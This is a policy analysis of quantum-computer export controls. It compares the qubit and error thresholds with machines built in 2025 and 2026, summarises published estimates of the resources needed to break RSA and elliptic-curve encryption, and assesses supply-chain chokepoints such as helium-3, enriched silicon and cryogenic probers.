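IBM describes its Nighthawk r2 chip, released in August 2026, as having 120 programmable qubits and 458 "physical quantum elements". The other 338 elements are couplers and reset devices, which the company calls virtually indistinguishable from qubits in engineering terms. Users don't program them, so under these definitions the chip should count as having 120 qubits, with an error limit of 0.1 per cent. If the couplers and reset devices also counted as qubits, the limit would be 0.3 per cent.

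A hypothetical machine with 40 qubits and an average error of 0.008 per cent needs a licence. One with 180 qubits and an error of 0.15 per cent doesn't, because its error is above the 0.1 per cent limit for its size. The first can run about 12,500 two-qubit gates per error and the second only about 670. But a supercomputer can store the full state of 40 qubits in about 18 terabytes of memory, so the machine that needs the licence can't compute anything its buyer couldn't already compute. No ordinary computer could store the full state of the 180-qubit machine.

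BIS argued for controlling small machines because a small system with extremely accurate qubits could be easier to scale up than a larger, less accurate one. At the lowest qubit counts, then, the limit addresses what a buyer might learn to build. That may be sensible, but it is a different purpose from withholding computing power.

### The machines of late 2026

The limits miss some of the best machines in the world. Helios, a 98-qubit trapped-ion computer made by the British-American company Quantinuum, set a new standard for accuracy, according to *Why this 98-qubit quantum computer is a big deal* (Vicinanza, 2026). When Quantinuum launched it in November 2025, it put the machine's average two-qubit error at about 0.08 per cent. A 98-qubit computer is controlled only if its error is no higher than 0.01 per cent, so on that figure Helios is not controlled, though it would need a licence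 if it had two more qubits and the same error.

Google's 105-qubit Willow chip was the first to show clearly that a larger surface code makes fewer errors, which is the basic requirement for a large machine. Its average two-qubit error at launch was 0.14 to 0.33 per cent, depending on the chip and the gate, according to Google. The limit at that size is 0.1 per cent, so Willow's error rate is also too high for the controls to apply.

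Nighthawk r2 needs a licence only if its average error is 0.1 per cent or less. In *Quantum computational advantage in random-circuit sampling on IBM superconducting quantum computers*, Sedrakyan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used 78 of Nighthawk r2's qubits to draw a million samples from random circuits in 22 seconds. They estimate that the Frontier supercomputer would take more than a thousand years to do the same. They ran the circuits through IBM's ordinary cloud service, which required no export.

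The machines with the most qubits are IBM's Condor, with 1,121, and an array of 1,180 built by the American company Atom Computing, according to *Quantum Horizon* (2026), an assessment of the threat to cryptocurrencies. Each needs a licence if its average error is 0.6 per cent or less. No machine in the assessment reaches 2,000 qubits.

The limits will probably start to cover leading commercial machines soon. Gibson (2026) reports in *IBM’s Quantum Nighthawk adds speed and quality* that IBM's next chip, Nighthawk r3, should run 10,000 operations accurately on 520 qubits. The error limit at that size is 0.4 per cent. If most of those operations are two-qubit gates, a machine at the limit would make about 40 errors in a run, so r3 will almost certainly need a lower error rate and will therefore need a licence.

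### The distance to code-breaking

In 2019 the standard estimate was that a quantum computer would need 20 million physical qubits and eight hours to break RSA-2048, a common form of RSA encryption that uses a 2,048-bit number. Gidney (2025), in *How to factor 2048 bit RSA integers*, cut this to under a million qubits and less than a week. *Shared Lookups and Lazy Residues* (2026) reduces the estimated time further by improving the arithmetic, while keeping Gidney's assumptions about the hardware. *Shor's algorithm compiled on cat qubits* (2026) reduces the estimated number of qubits by assuming a kind of superconducting qubit that is designed to suppress one of the two main types of error and so needs less error correction.

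Elliptic-curve encryption, which protects most cryptocurrencies and much web traffic, looks easier to break. *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities* (2026), published in March by researchers from Google, the Ethereum Foundation and Stanford, estimates that breaking it would take fewer than 500,000 physical qubits. The researchers withheld their circuits and instead published a cryptographic proof of the circuits' properties. By June someone else had openly published a construction that needed comparable resources, according to *Brief introduction to post-quantum cryptography in industrial applications* (2026).

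| Target | Assumed hardware | Physical qubits | Time | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RSA-2048 | Surface code | 1 million | 2.66 days | *Shared Lookups and Lazy Residues* |
| RSA-2048 | Surface code | 3.18 million | 16.2 hours | *Shared Lookups and Lazy Residues* |
| RSA-2048 | Cat qubits | 22,593 | 3.14 days | *Shor's algorithm compiled on cat qubits* |
| RSA-2048 | Cat qubits | About 611,000 | 1.25 hours | *Shor's algorithm compiled on cat qubits* |
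| 256-bit elliptic curve | Surface code | Under 500,000 | Minutes | *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies* |
| 256-bit elliptic curve | Cat qubits | Up to 30,000 | 1 hour | *Shor's algorithm compiled on cat qubits* |

The lowest figure, 10,000 qubits, comes from work on neutral atoms. *Shor's algorithm is possible with as few as 10,000 reconfigurable atomic qubits* (2026) estimates that faster versions would need about 19,000 to 26,000 qubits to break elliptic-curve cryptography and 67,000 to 102,000 to break RSA-2048.

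When BIS wrote its rule in 2024, the standard estimate of the qubits needed to break RSA-2048 was 10,000 times the rule's highest threshold, 2,000 qubits. The lowest estimate for any version of Shor's algorithm is now five times that threshold. This makes 2,000 qubits look less arbitrary, though all of these are estimates for machines nobody has built. The low estimates also assume more demanding hardware. *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies* discusses a design called Pinnacle, which needs fewer than 100,000 qubits to break RSA-2048 but takes nearly a month and requires each qubit to connect to ten others. Such a machine could be harder to build than a larger one with simpler wiring.

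Most of the fall came from better algorithms and error correction. A government that wants to keep its limit a fixed distance from the performance needed to break codes would therefore have to track these advances as closely as it tracks hardware.

### What qubit count and gate error leave out

Among machines with the same type of hardware and method of error correction, those with more qubits and fewer errors are closer to breaking codes, but these measures don't reliably show which of two different types is closer. A cat qubit and an ordinary superconducting qubit count the same on the ladder, yet a surface-code machine would need 44 times as many qubits as a cat-qubit machine to factor RSA-2048 in about the same time, three days.

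Connectivity beyond the minimum also does not affect a machine's place on the ladder. In many superconducting chips a qubit can interact only with its immediate neighbours, whereas trapped-ion and neutral-atom machines can move distant qubits together. Better connectivity allows error-correcting codes that need fewer physical qubits per logical qubit, which explains much of the saving in the neutral-atom and Pinnacle designs.

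The limits also omit speed. Nighthawk r2 runs about 100,000 circuits per second, 25 times as many as IBM's previous Heron chips, but the two are in the same size band and have similar gate accuracy. How much speed matters depends on the threat. An intelligence service reading old messages can wait three days for a key, but at 2.66 days per key, one machine would break only about 137 keys a year, so the service would have to choose its targets carefully. Someone trying to steal cryptocurrency while a payment is going through would have only minutes.

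Linked machines are a more practical problem for the rule. Suppose a company sells a buyer two 90-qubit computers, each with an average error of 0.09 per cent. Neither needs a licence, but if the buyer joins them, the resulting 180-qubit computer would have needed one. Nield (2026), in *Success! IBM Hits 99% Accuracy Transferring Quantum Information Between Chips*, reports that IBM researchers transferred quantum information between two chips with 99 per cent accuracy in October 2026. That is much less accurate than a good gate, but one or two poor links among several hundred good ones would hardly change the average error on which the limit depends.

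BIS anticipated part of this by including in the entry "coherent interconnects" specially designed for a listed computer, so the buyer would probably have to make the link or find another supplier. Officials would still have to decide when two processors count as one computer. IBM plans to link two r3 chips in 2027, and *China unveils first-of-its-kind 'dual-core' quantum computer* (Bradley, 2026) describes a Chinese machine that already has two independent arrays of neutral atoms in one processor. Under the definition of "connected", the answer should depend on whether the machine can perform gates between qubits in different chips or arrays.

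### Other ways to measure capability

Besides logical qubits and verified performance, Kop suggests limits based on size, weight, power and cost. Logical qubits are the obvious candidate, since code-breaking estimates start from them. One version of the March 2026 estimate for elliptic curves needs 90 million Toffoli gates on a machine with 1,200 logical qubits, and another needs 70 million on a machine with 1,450. (A Toffoli gate flips one qubit if two others are both 1, and is among the most expensive operations on an error-corrected machine.)

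A count of logical qubits is misleading by itself, though. *A chilled processor finished a calculation in 15 minutes* (Rojas, 2026) reports that IBM and the University of Chicago ran a calculation on 70 logical qubits in autumn 2026, which is 6 per cent of the 1,200 that the attack needs. But the run used only 468 T gates, the demanding operations from which engineers build Toffoli gates, and the attack needs about 200,000 times as many Toffoli gates as the run had T gates. The run's logical error rate was about a tenth of its physical error rate, while an attack of 90 million steps needs a rate of roughly one error in a hundred million steps or better.

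Manufacturers can also get very different counts from similar hardware. Quantinuum has shown 48 logical qubits on the 98-qubit Helios. Quantum.world's *The Daily · Saturday 21 November 2026* (2026) reports that the company used 97 physical qubits for 12 logical ones in a trial with the bank JPMorganChase. Using more physical qubits for each logical qubit generally gives better protection, so the machine with the lower count may be more capable.

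A better limit would combine the number of logical qubits with the number of operations they can perform before one is likely to fail. A government might, for example, require a licence for 100 logical qubits that can complete a million operations. Helios may already be approaching that reliability. *'A new record in quantum error correction'* (Hughes, 2026) reports a failure rate of 0.0005 per cent, or five in a million. That record does not change Helios's position on the ladder, because BIS counts only physical errors, before correction.

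BIS may have had good reason to base its limits on physical rather than logical qubits. Logical performance depends partly on software, which the buyer can replace after the sale. *Error-Corrected Memory and Logic on a Heavy-Hex Superconducting-Qubit Processor* (2026) describes experiments on a 156-qubit chip with some poor components. The team worked around the worst components, used better information about the noise to decode errors and discarded some suspect runs. Together, these steps reduced logical errors by up to 35 per cent on the same chip. Even if an exporter's tests correctly put a computer below a logical limit, the customer could later raise it above the limit with new software.

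Using verified performance would let officials measure what the whole machine does, but choosing the task is difficult. Many demonstrations involve sampling from circuits that ordinary computers supposedly can't simulate, and ordinary computers keep catching up. *Classical sampling of verifiable graph-state quantum advantage experiments* (2026) matched two such experiments on eight graphics processors, with better quality and in similar or less time. This was possible partly because the features that made the results checkable also made them easier to simulate. If a licence depended on beating ordinary computers at a task like this, a machine could drop off the control list because someone wrote a better program for ordinary computers.

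A small version of a code-breaking problem would be a better test. *Shor's algorithm compiled on cat qubits* proposes a 512-bit discrete logarithm as an intermediate benchmark, which would take about 6,700 cat qubits and 21 minutes. Anyone could check the answer on a laptop, and success would show real progress towards the feared code-breaking capability. Existing machines are much too small for it, so a government would need easier versions to get any warning. The national measurement centre that Executive Order 14413 calls for would be a natural place to develop them.

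Size, weight, power and cost are poor guides to what a quantum computer can calculate. Military engineers use these measures for equipment that has to fit on an aircraft, a submarine or a soldier's back. A quantum sensor that shrinks from the size of a laboratory bench to that of a shoebox gains military uses, so a size limit could make sense for sensors. But an intelligence agency can put a code-breaking computer in a warehouse, and the most dangerous machine might well be the largest. Cost and power could still help officials judge who can afford to run one.

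### Where the numbers came from

The governments that adopted the ladder have explained very little of it. *Export Controls as Innovation Marketing?* (Nguyen, 2025) documents that eleven countries, from Spain to the Netherlands, introduced virtually identical limits between May 2023 and October 2024. The European governments gave no technical reasons for the numbers. The Dutch minister wrote only that quantum computers make a crucial contribution to certain advanced military applications.

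New Scientist's Matthew Sparkes drew attention to this in 2024. The British government refused to explain its reasoning to the magazine, citing security, according to a contemporary summary, *Multiple governments around the world have secretly agreed to restrict the export*. The French embassy attributed the limits to several years of multilateral negotiations under the Wassenaar Arrangement. This suggests that much of the text originated in the Wassenaar regime before like-minded governments went ahead without the regime. Scientists told New Scientist they were baffled, and some called the limits pointless.

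BIS has since given the fullest public explanation, but it is short. The agency wrote that larger machines can tolerate more errors and still correct them, and that the tolerable error rate levels off at about 1 per cent near 2,000 qubits. It cited no studies and, as Nguyen points out, didn't explain the individual steps. It also didn't explain why the error condition disappears at 2,000 qubits instead of settling at 1 per cent. A 2,000-qubit machine with a 5 per cent error rate would need a licence, although it couldn't use the surface code to correct its errors.

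The surface-code formula partly explains the steps. If a whole machine is used to encode a single logical qubit, 100 physical qubits at 0.1 per cent error allow a code of distance 7, with a logical error of about one in 10,000. With 350 qubits at 0.3 per cent, the distance is 13 and the error about one in 4,600. With 1,100 qubits at 0.6 per cent, the distance is 23 and the error about one in 460. In each case the logical qubit is more reliable than the physical ones. This calculation is rough and may not be how the negotiators chose the steps, but it fits BIS's remark that larger machines can tolerate more errors.

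If that is the reasoning, the ladder marks roughly the point at which a machine can make one decent logical qubit. Breaking elliptic-curve encryption takes more than a thousand logical qubits of much higher quality. A government could reasonably want to control the earlier stage, since a rival that reaches it has solved many of the hard engineering problems. But it could have published that reason, which would hardly have helped anyone build a quantum computer. The secrecy has mainly made it harder for outsiders to tell when the thresholds need changing.

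### Controlling a machine that doesn't exist yet

Nguyen sees a deeper problem than poor explanation. No government had a 2,000-qubit computer to withhold when it adopted the limit, and Nguyen argues that no fully useful quantum computer existed. Laboratories, prototypes, components and skilled people did exist, so on this view the controls mainly regulate knowledge, by limiting who may learn from whom while researchers try to build such a computer. Nguyen thinks that governments were responding to shared visions of what quantum computers might become, and that the controls may also work as "innovation marketing", signalling that a country has technology worth protecting.

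The argument is strongest for the highest of the eight steps. The other seven cover machines of sizes that companies have built or soon will. IBM plans to pass 1,000 qubits in 2027, according to the headline of a press release about Nighthawk (IBM, 2026). But Helios and Willow both appear to fall outside the limits, so Nguyen is closer to the truth about the lower steps than the 34-qubit starting point suggests.

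How the entries fit together also supports Nguyen. BIS controls chips specially designed for a listed computer and, separately, the know-how for developing those chips. An engineer designing a chip for a future 2,000-qubit machine could therefore need a licence to send the drawings abroad years before the rule applies to any finished hardware, if it ever does.

Whether this is a fault depends on what the control is for. If the hard part of building a quantum computer is learning how, a government that waits until the computer is finished will act too late. But Nguyen's point does show that the limits burden researchers well before they burden computer exporters, so a government can't justify the limits on the grounds that hardly any machines meet them.

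Defenders of early limits can reply that such limits disrupt less trade. Few companies lose sales when hardly any product exceeds the limit, and firms can plan around it before they have customers. Governments can also agree on a rule more easily before any of them has a large industry to protect. This argument is fair for 2024, but it weakens every year that the limits stay the same. Once a 520-qubit machine is a normal commercial product, its makers will need a licence for every foreign sale that no exception covers, and the early limit will have become an ordinary restriction on trade. The argument therefore holds only if a government is willing to raise its limits as the market catches up.

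## Identifying chokepoints in materials and cleanroom tools

Limiting exports of finished quantum computers doesn't stop a rival from building its own. To slow that effort, a government has to withhold something the rival's engineers need and can't easily replace. Many of the candidates are in the lowest layers of the quantum stack, which include the materials and the tools that turn them into chips.

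### When an input is a chokepoint

A chokepoint is an input that a group of governments can keep from a rival for long enough to matter. Officials can check four conditions:

1. The rival's engineers need the input for the machine in question.
2. Few suppliers can make it to the required quality.
3. The governments of those suppliers are willing to refuse the rival.
4. The rival would take longer to replace the input than the control has to last.

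Whether an input meets the second and third conditions depends on how much of it the rival needs. If cooperating governments control 95 per cent of the world's output of a material, but the rival's quantum programme needs only 1 per cent, the remaining producers can supply five times that amount. Quantum programmes often need very little. CNAS puts American demand for silicon-28 at around 10 kilograms a year, and for refined rubidium-87, which some atomic machines and sensors use, at less than 1 kilogram. A single willing producer or a modest stockpile could meet demand on that scale.

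An input can also have few suppliers simply because it has few customers, and a government gains little by withholding such an input if it is cheap to replace. For example, according to CNAS, the market for quantum-grade versions of the tiny lasers in chip-scale atomic clocks is about 50,000 a year, which fit on roughly ten wafers, and American manufacturers have repeatedly dropped them in favour of products that sell in larger numbers. A state that wanted these lasers could pay a factory to make ten wafers. Few firms make the special crystals used in high-power optical isolators, but CNAS estimates that the United States could start growing them for under $5 million.

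A country's own supply problems are a poor guide to what it can withhold. CNAS sorts American supply problems into three groups: dependence on foreign suppliers, too little domestic capacity, and technology that nobody can yet make well enough. If the United States buys a component mainly from China, any leverage belongs to China. If nobody makes a good enough version, there is nothing to withhold yet. Officials planning export controls on China need a list of China's shortages instead.

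### What the Quantum Criticality Index measures

The Quantum Criticality Index (QCI) is the most developed attempt to put numbers on this. It grew out of a project at the Stanford Center for Responsible Quantum Technology on weak points in the supply of raw materials. Cho, Kop and Lee (2026), in *Strategic governance of quantum supply chains*, score an input on three axes, using twelve indicators:

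| Axis | Indicators |
|---|---|
| Supply risk | Number of source countries, dominance of one supplier, import dependence, political stability, environmental and social regulation, market concentration, production growth |
| Substitutability | One combined estimate of how hard the input is to replace, including redesign and the time needed to qualify an alternative |
| Strategic significance | Demand growth, domestic demand, price volatility, presence on the Wassenaar control list |

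The indicators come in different units, so the method converts each to a score from 0 to 100. If X is an input's value on an indicator, and X_min and X_max are the lowest and highest values in the data, the score is 100 × (X − X_min) / (X_max − X_min). For some indicators, such as the number of source countries, a low value means more risk, so the analyst has to reverse the scale. A neural network then combines the twelve scores into one. Finally, a search program looks for combinations of conditions that would produce the worst result, such as a jump in demand combined with a new export restriction.

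Cho and colleagues collected 5,184 values for two groups of materials, molybdenum and a selection of rare earths, across 216 countries. They place the materials on a chart but give no numerical scores. They also don't explain where they got the target scores that the network learns to predict, so outsiders would struggle to check the combined result.

A simplified calculation for molybdenum and helium-3 shows roughly how the index behaves. It measures supply risk only by market concentration, the sum of the squares of the producers' shares, which is 1 for a monopoly and close to 0 for a market with many small producers. Cho and colleagues put molybdenum output in 2023 at about 260,000 tonnes, of which China produced 110,000 and the top five countries together 93 per cent. If the other four had equal shares, the concentration would be about 0.24. For helium-3, CNAS estimates that the United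 States supplies 8,000 to 10,000 litres a year and a newer Canadian source 5,000 to 10,000. Using the midpoint of each range and leaving out Russia's irregular exports gives a concentration of about 0.50.

| | Helium-3 | Molybdenum | Origin of the numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Market concentration × 100 | 50 | 24 | Calculated from the figures above |
| Difficulty of replacement | 80 | 40 | Illustrative |
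| Strategic significance | 70 | 40 | Illustrative |
| Average, with equal weights | 67 | 35 | Illustrative |

Helium-3 scores much higher. On the paper's chart, however, molybdenum has moved towards the most critical corner, partly because of China's export licensing, which this calculation leaves out. If Russia started selling China 2,000 litres of helium-3 a year, concentration would fall to 0.41 and the average would drop from 67 to 64. A dilution refrigerator needs 10 to 100 litres, so each year's sales would fill between 20 and 200 of them. The other suppliers would lose most of their leverage over Chinese laboratories, even though the score would hardly change.

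The index is misleading for export-control officials in other ways too, because it measures supply risks to buyers. Political instability in a supplier country raises the score, but a government that wants to withhold an input is better off if the suppliers are in stable, friendly countries. Being on the Wassenaar list also raises the score, so officials who used the index to choose what to control would be counting earlier control decisions as evidence. The scaling also distorts scores when there are few inputs to compare. With only two materials, the formula scores one 0 and the other 100 on price volatility, however close the two really are.

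Cho and colleagues also suggest measuring the share of suppliers inside allied countries, which is much closer to what an export-control official needs. They cite a finding that over 90 per cent of high-purity processing for critical quantum components takes place outside NATO, and treat this as concentration in "non-allied jurisdictions". But Japan is outside NATO and has adopted quantum controls, so the figure doesn't measure how much of that processing a hostile government could cut off, or how much the supplier group could withhold.

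The index is better suited to deciding what to stockpile or subsidise. *Governing the Rule Space* (2026), a paper on regulating quantum technologies, discusses using the index to help manage Europe's own supply chain, alongside funding for pilot production lines and common technical standards.

### How the answer changes with the hardware

CNAS rates how much each type of quantum computer depends on three groups of technology:

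| Hardware type | Lasers and optics | Cryogenics | Special materials and chipmaking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral atoms and trapped ions | Core | Limited or unnecessary | Supporting |
| Photons | Core | Core | Core |
| Superconducting circuits and semiconductor spins | Supporting | Core | Core |
| Colour centres (engineered defects in crystals such as diamond) | Core | Limited or unnecessary | Core |

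No column has "core" in every row, so restricting any single group of technologies would not stop every type of machine. The groups are also broad, and machines that rely on the same group can need different things from it. Photonic computers need cryogenics because their light detectors work only when cold, but ordinary helium-4 can cool most of these detectors to the few kelvin they need, so a ban on helium-3 would not affect them. Superconducting and spin qubits both need special materials, but a superconducting chip needs very clean niobium, aluminium or tantalum, and has no particular use for silicon-28.

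A control on any one material can achieve only a limited amount while the best hardware type is unknown. Suppose officials see a 20 per cent chance that a rival's first code-breaking machine will use silicon spins, and expect that cutting off enriched silicon would delay such a machine by five years. The average delay from the control is then one year, or less if the rival switches to another type.

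Chokepoints can also change over time. CNAS expects the supply chains for quantum computers five or ten years from now to differ considerably from those for today's small machines. Cho and colleagues would recalculate the weights in their score as the technology shifts, for example from molybdenum and niobium towards lithium niobate if photonic machines pull ahead, but a control list is much harder to adjust.

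### Enriched silicon and germanium

Silicon-29, the isotope that disturbs spin qubits in silicon, makes up about 4.7 per cent of the natural element. Germanium-73, which has the same effect in germanium, makes up nearly 8 per cent. Spin qubits still work in natural material, but they lose their state sooner than in material purified of these isotopes.

Three entries on the American list cover the purified material in different forms:

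| Entry | Wording | In practice |
|---|---|---|
| 3C907 | "Epitaxial materials consisting of a 'substrate' having at least one epitaxially grown layer" | Wafers with a purified crystal layer grown on top |
| 3C908 | "Fluorides, hydrides, chlorides, of silicon or germanium" | Compounds used for separating isotopes and growing layers |
| 3C909 | "Silicon, silicon oxides, germanium or germanium oxides" | Solids, including ingots and bare wafers |

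All three use the same limit. Silicon needs a licence if it has an "isotopic impurity less than 0.08%" of isotopes "other than silicon-28 or silicon-30". The only other stable isotope is silicon-29, so the entries in effect control silicon that contains less than 0.08 per cent of the isotope that disrupts qubits. For germanium, the only stable isotope that counts as an impurity is germanium-73.

This is the best-drafted threshold in the quantum rule. It follows directly from the physics of the qubit, and it leaves natural silicon, the basis of the chip industry, uncontrolled. It is also easy to check because, as BIS points out, sellers normally supply a certificate of isotopic composition. A seller can't get around it by shipping the material at an earlier stage, since the same threshold applies to the gas, the ingot and the finished wafer.

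The limit leaves a gap just above it. In an idealised separation plant, each stage cuts the ratio of silicon-29 to silicon-28 by the same factor, so the number of stages depends on the logarithm of the total reduction. Going from natural silicon to 0.1 per cent silicon-29 takes about 95 per cent of the stages needed to reach 0.08 per cent. A buyer can therefore import material at 0.1 per cent without a licence under these entries, with nearly all the separation already done.

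Supply is the bigger weakness. CNAS reports that only a few facilities in the world enrich these isotopes on an industrial scale, including plants in Russia and South Africa, and that American users of silicon-28 depend on Russia as a source. The Quantum Insider reports that some of the capacity is in China. If a Chinese spin-qubit programme needs about as much as American users do, around 10 kilograms a year, one Russian or Chinese plant could probably supply it. Small amounts can be made without a plant. Cho and colleagues cite work at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology that enriched silicon beyond 99.9999 per cent in the laboratory.

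Enriched silicon therefore meets the first condition for one type of hardware and loosely meets the second, but it fails the third. The entries might still do some good at the wafer stage, because growing a thin, clean layer across a large wafer is harder than buying the isotope, and few factories do it for quantum devices. That would be a reason to keep 3C907, but it is a weak reason to control the raw isotope in 3C908 and 3C909.

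### Helium-3

Dilution refrigerators need helium-3, which is extremely rare in nature. Nearly all of the supply comes from the decay of tritium, a radioactive form of hydrogen that governments make for nuclear weapons and that also builds up in some reactors. About half of a tritium stock decays in twelve years, so a kilogram of tritium yields roughly 400 litres of helium-3 a year. Nobody can speed up the decay, and a higher price adds little to the supply in the short run.

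CNAS estimates the American and Canadian supply of helium-3 at 13,000 to 20,000 litres a year, which quantum laboratories share with makers of neutron detectors, medical researchers and others. A litre costs $2,500 to $3,000, so the gas for one refrigerator costs between $25,000 and $300,000. Russia's state nuclear company also produces some but has exported it inconsistently since 2008. The US Department of Energy has agreed to buy three litres from the Moon, less than one refrigerator needs, for delivery by 2029.

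Helium-3 is closer to being a chokepoint than enriched silicon is. Superconducting and spin-qubit machines need it, and two of the three known supplier countries cooperate closely, with Russia the obvious exception. China's nuclear weapons and heavy-water reactors are possible domestic sources, although CNAS doesn't list China as a supplier. The 2024 rule has no entry for helium-3, but an older entry, 1C232, covers the gas because of its nuclear uses. That entry exempts devices containing less than a gram (7 to 8 litres), but even a small dilution refrigerator usually holds more.

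Cutting off helium-3 supplies would hurt a growing programme much more than an established one, because a refrigerator circulates the gas in a closed loop and a laboratory that already has it can keep using it for years. CNAS estimates that helium-3 recovered from old border-security detectors could meet America's quantum demand for close to a decade, and other countries with such detectors could recover smaller amounts. Some laboratories can also use magnetic refrigerators, which reach temperatures well below 1 kelvin without helium-3, but these can't yet easily replace helium-3 refrigerators for cooling a large quantum processor.

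Helium-3 is useful for stack-aware control mainly because the amount a buyer needs rises with the size of the machine. A laboratory with one refrigerator needs tens of litres. CNAS expects a superconducting machine with millions of qubits to need dozens or even hundreds of today's refrigerators. A hundred of them at 50 litres each would take 5,000 litres, a quarter or more of a year's American and Canadian supply. Governments could allow small sales to ordinary physics laboratories and scrutinise large or repeated orders. Few other materials offer such a natural threshold, but it would work only if sellers in different countries compared their records.

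### Diamond and lithium niobate

Some quantum devices use a missing atom next to a nitrogen or silicon atom in a diamond crystal. Lasers can set and read the spin of this defect, in some cases at room temperature. These defects are mainly used in sensors and in memories for quantum networks, though a few companies are building small computers with them. The diamond has to be very pure, so manufacturers grow it from gas instead of mining it.

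Element Six, a British company owned by De Beers, is the leading supplier of diamond for quantum research. Cho and colleagues count this as a chokepoint because the company dominates the Western supply. But CNAS found several Chinese firms advertising such diamond and seeking customers in the United States and Europe, so Chinese laboratories can presumably buy it from them too. American firms also make some, though there is little sign of production on whole wafers.

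The United States controls some diamond under an older entry, 3C001.f, which covers wafers with several stacked diamond layers. Unlike the silicon entries, it doesn't specify isotopes or defects, so it doesn't distinguish quantum-grade diamond from diamond for ordinary electronics. Better drafting wouldn't help much while Chinese suppliers are looking for foreign customers.

Thin-film lithium niobate is a very thin layer of crystal on a wafer. Applying a voltage changes how the crystal transmits light. Engineers use it for fast switches and for changing the colour of laser light. It is important for photonic quantum computers, and increasingly for atomic ones as their builders shrink the optics onto chips. Telecommunications companies and data centres want the same wafers, so export controls on them would affect industries far beyond quantum technology.

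China holds most of the leverage here. According to CNAS, the Chinese companies CASTECH and NanoLN dominate the market together with Japan's Sumitomo Metal Mining and NTT, and American customers have recently run into restrictions on Chinese supply. American firms grow bulk crystals of the material but have no established commercial-scale production of thin-film wafers. China doesn't have a complete chokepoint, because Japanese companies can supply the United States. CNAS thinks that $100 million to $300 million could start lasting American production of the wafers. Other crystals can also be used. The American company PsiQuantum makes its optical switches with barium titanate, on a production line built around its own needs.

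The 2024 rule added no entry for lithium niobate wafers. The American list does cover some finished modulators, which engineers often make from this material, if they are fast enough and need little enough voltage. It is sensible to set the limit on the device, because a wafer has no measurable speed until someone makes a device from it.

### A better candidate inside the refrigerator

The strongest chokepoint in CNAS's survey may be a group of materials that the 2024 rule doesn't list. The mechanical coolers in dilution refrigerators, and in many warmer systems, need materials that can store and release heat at a few kelvin, where most solids can store almost none. Toshiba makes nearly all the holmium copper, one of these materials. Another Japanese firm, Konoshima Chemical, is the only source of two others, both gadolinium compounds.

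A control on these materials would affect superconducting, spin and photonic machines, a wider range than helium-3 covers, and would need only the Japanese government's agreement. The fourth condition, the time needed to replace them, is uncertain. CNAS names a Chinese company, Lihan, among the makers of pulse-tube coolers. If Lihan buys its heat-storing materials from Japan, the chokepoint is real for now, but if it has a Chinese source, China has already found a replacement. Officials would probably learn more from finding out where Lihan gets these materials than from another general index.

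A broad ban on selling the materials could affect medical equipment, because hospital scanners with superconducting magnets use similar coolers. Toshiba's product also depends on holmium, which comes mainly from mines in China and Russia. If Japan refused to sell the finished material, China could respond by refusing to sell the metal.

### How engineers make a quantum chip

Cleanroom tools come next in the stack. To judge which of them a government could control, it helps to follow a superconducting chip through the process:

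1. Engineers clean a silicon or sapphire wafer and deposit a thin metal film on it in a vacuum.
2. They coat the film with a light-sensitive layer, project a pattern onto it and wash part of the layer away.
3. They etch off the exposed metal, which leaves the wiring and the larger parts of each qubit.
4. For the Josephson junctions, they usually draw a finer pattern with an electron beam. They evaporate aluminium onto the wafer at one angle, let in a little oxygen to form the barrier, and evaporate more aluminium at another angle so that the two layers overlap.
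5. They remove the leftover coating, cut the wafer into chips, connect the wires and test the chips cold.

A silicon-spin chip starts with a different material and needs finer patterns:

1. Engineers grow a layer of enriched silicon on an ordinary wafer, often from a gas such as silane and sometimes between layers of silicon-germanium.
2. They add a very thin insulating layer.
3. They pattern several overlapping sets of electrodes, each a few tens of nanometres wide, which trap single electrons.
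4. They add electrical contacts and wiring, then test the devices cold.

The cold test is the main step for which an ordinary chip plant has no suitable machine. Entry 3B904 covers wafer probers that are "Designed to test devices at temperatures less than or equal to 4.5 K" and "Designed to accommodate wafer diameters greater than or equal to 100 mm". A machine needs a licence only if it meets both conditions, so a university can still buy a cold prober for small samples without one.

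Wafer size separates research from industrial development reasonably well, but it doesn't separate quantum work from other uses of these probers, which BIS says include detectors and other cold electronics. The probers are also more useful for some types of quantum hardware than others. Aluminium becomes superconducting only below about 1.2 kelvin, so a prober at 4 kelvin can't run an aluminium qubit. Silicon-spin developers gain more because they can learn a good deal about their devices at a few kelvin.

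The market for cryogenic probers looks small, with suppliers in friendly countries. Intel, for example, developed an early 300 mm cryogenic prober with the Finnish companies Bluefors and Afore. There is much less public evidence on how long a Chinese manufacturer would need to make one. A rival can also test devices in refrigerators without a prober. If a laboratory tests 20 devices in each two-day cool-down, testing 1,000 devices takes 100 days with one refrigerator but only ten days with ten. Controlling probers therefore makes development slower and more expensive, and the delay depends on whether the rival can get enough refrigerators.

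### Whether governments can control shared tools

The remaining tools serve ordinary chipmakers first and quantum engineers second. The American list already covers the more advanced versions of many of them, with limits chosen for the chip industry:

| Tool | Use in quantum chips | Examples of the existing American limits |
|---|---|---|
| Optical lithography | Wiring, larger qubit parts, some spin-qubit electrodes | Light shorter than 193 nm; or features of 45 nm or less with very precise alignment |
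| Electron-beam writer | Josephson junctions, spin-qubit electrodes | Beam of 15 nm or less, or an alignment error below 27 nm |
| Crystal growth | Enriched silicon layers | Certain multi-chamber machines that grow silicon at 685 °C or below |
| Metal deposition | Superconducting films | Particular processes for cobalt, tungsten, ruthenium and other chip metals |
| Dry etching | Shaping films and electrodes | Machines that remove silicon-germanium at least 100 times faster than silicon |
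| Scanning electron microscope | Inspection | Highly precise models for imaging chips, except those that take standard wafer carriers |

These limits often do not cover what a quantum engineer needs. The list defines a lithography machine's smallest feature as 0.25 times the wavelength of its light, divided by the numerical aperture, a measure of how widely the lens gathers light. For an older scanner with 193 nm light and an aperture of 0.93, the result is 52 nm, so the 45 nm limit does not cover it. Such a machine can still print a Josephson junction, which is typically one or two hundred nanometres across. The deposition limits do not mention niobium or tantalum, two of the main superconducting metals.

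Silicon-spin chips are closer to the limits because their electrodes are smaller. China also needs a licence for the listed machines that grow silicon layers, so the chip controls probably already slow Chinese spin-qubit developers somewhat. But a laboratory building one quantum machine may need only a few good chips, so it could make them with an electron beam, which draws the pattern bit by bit and is far too slow to produce the millions of chips a phone maker needs.

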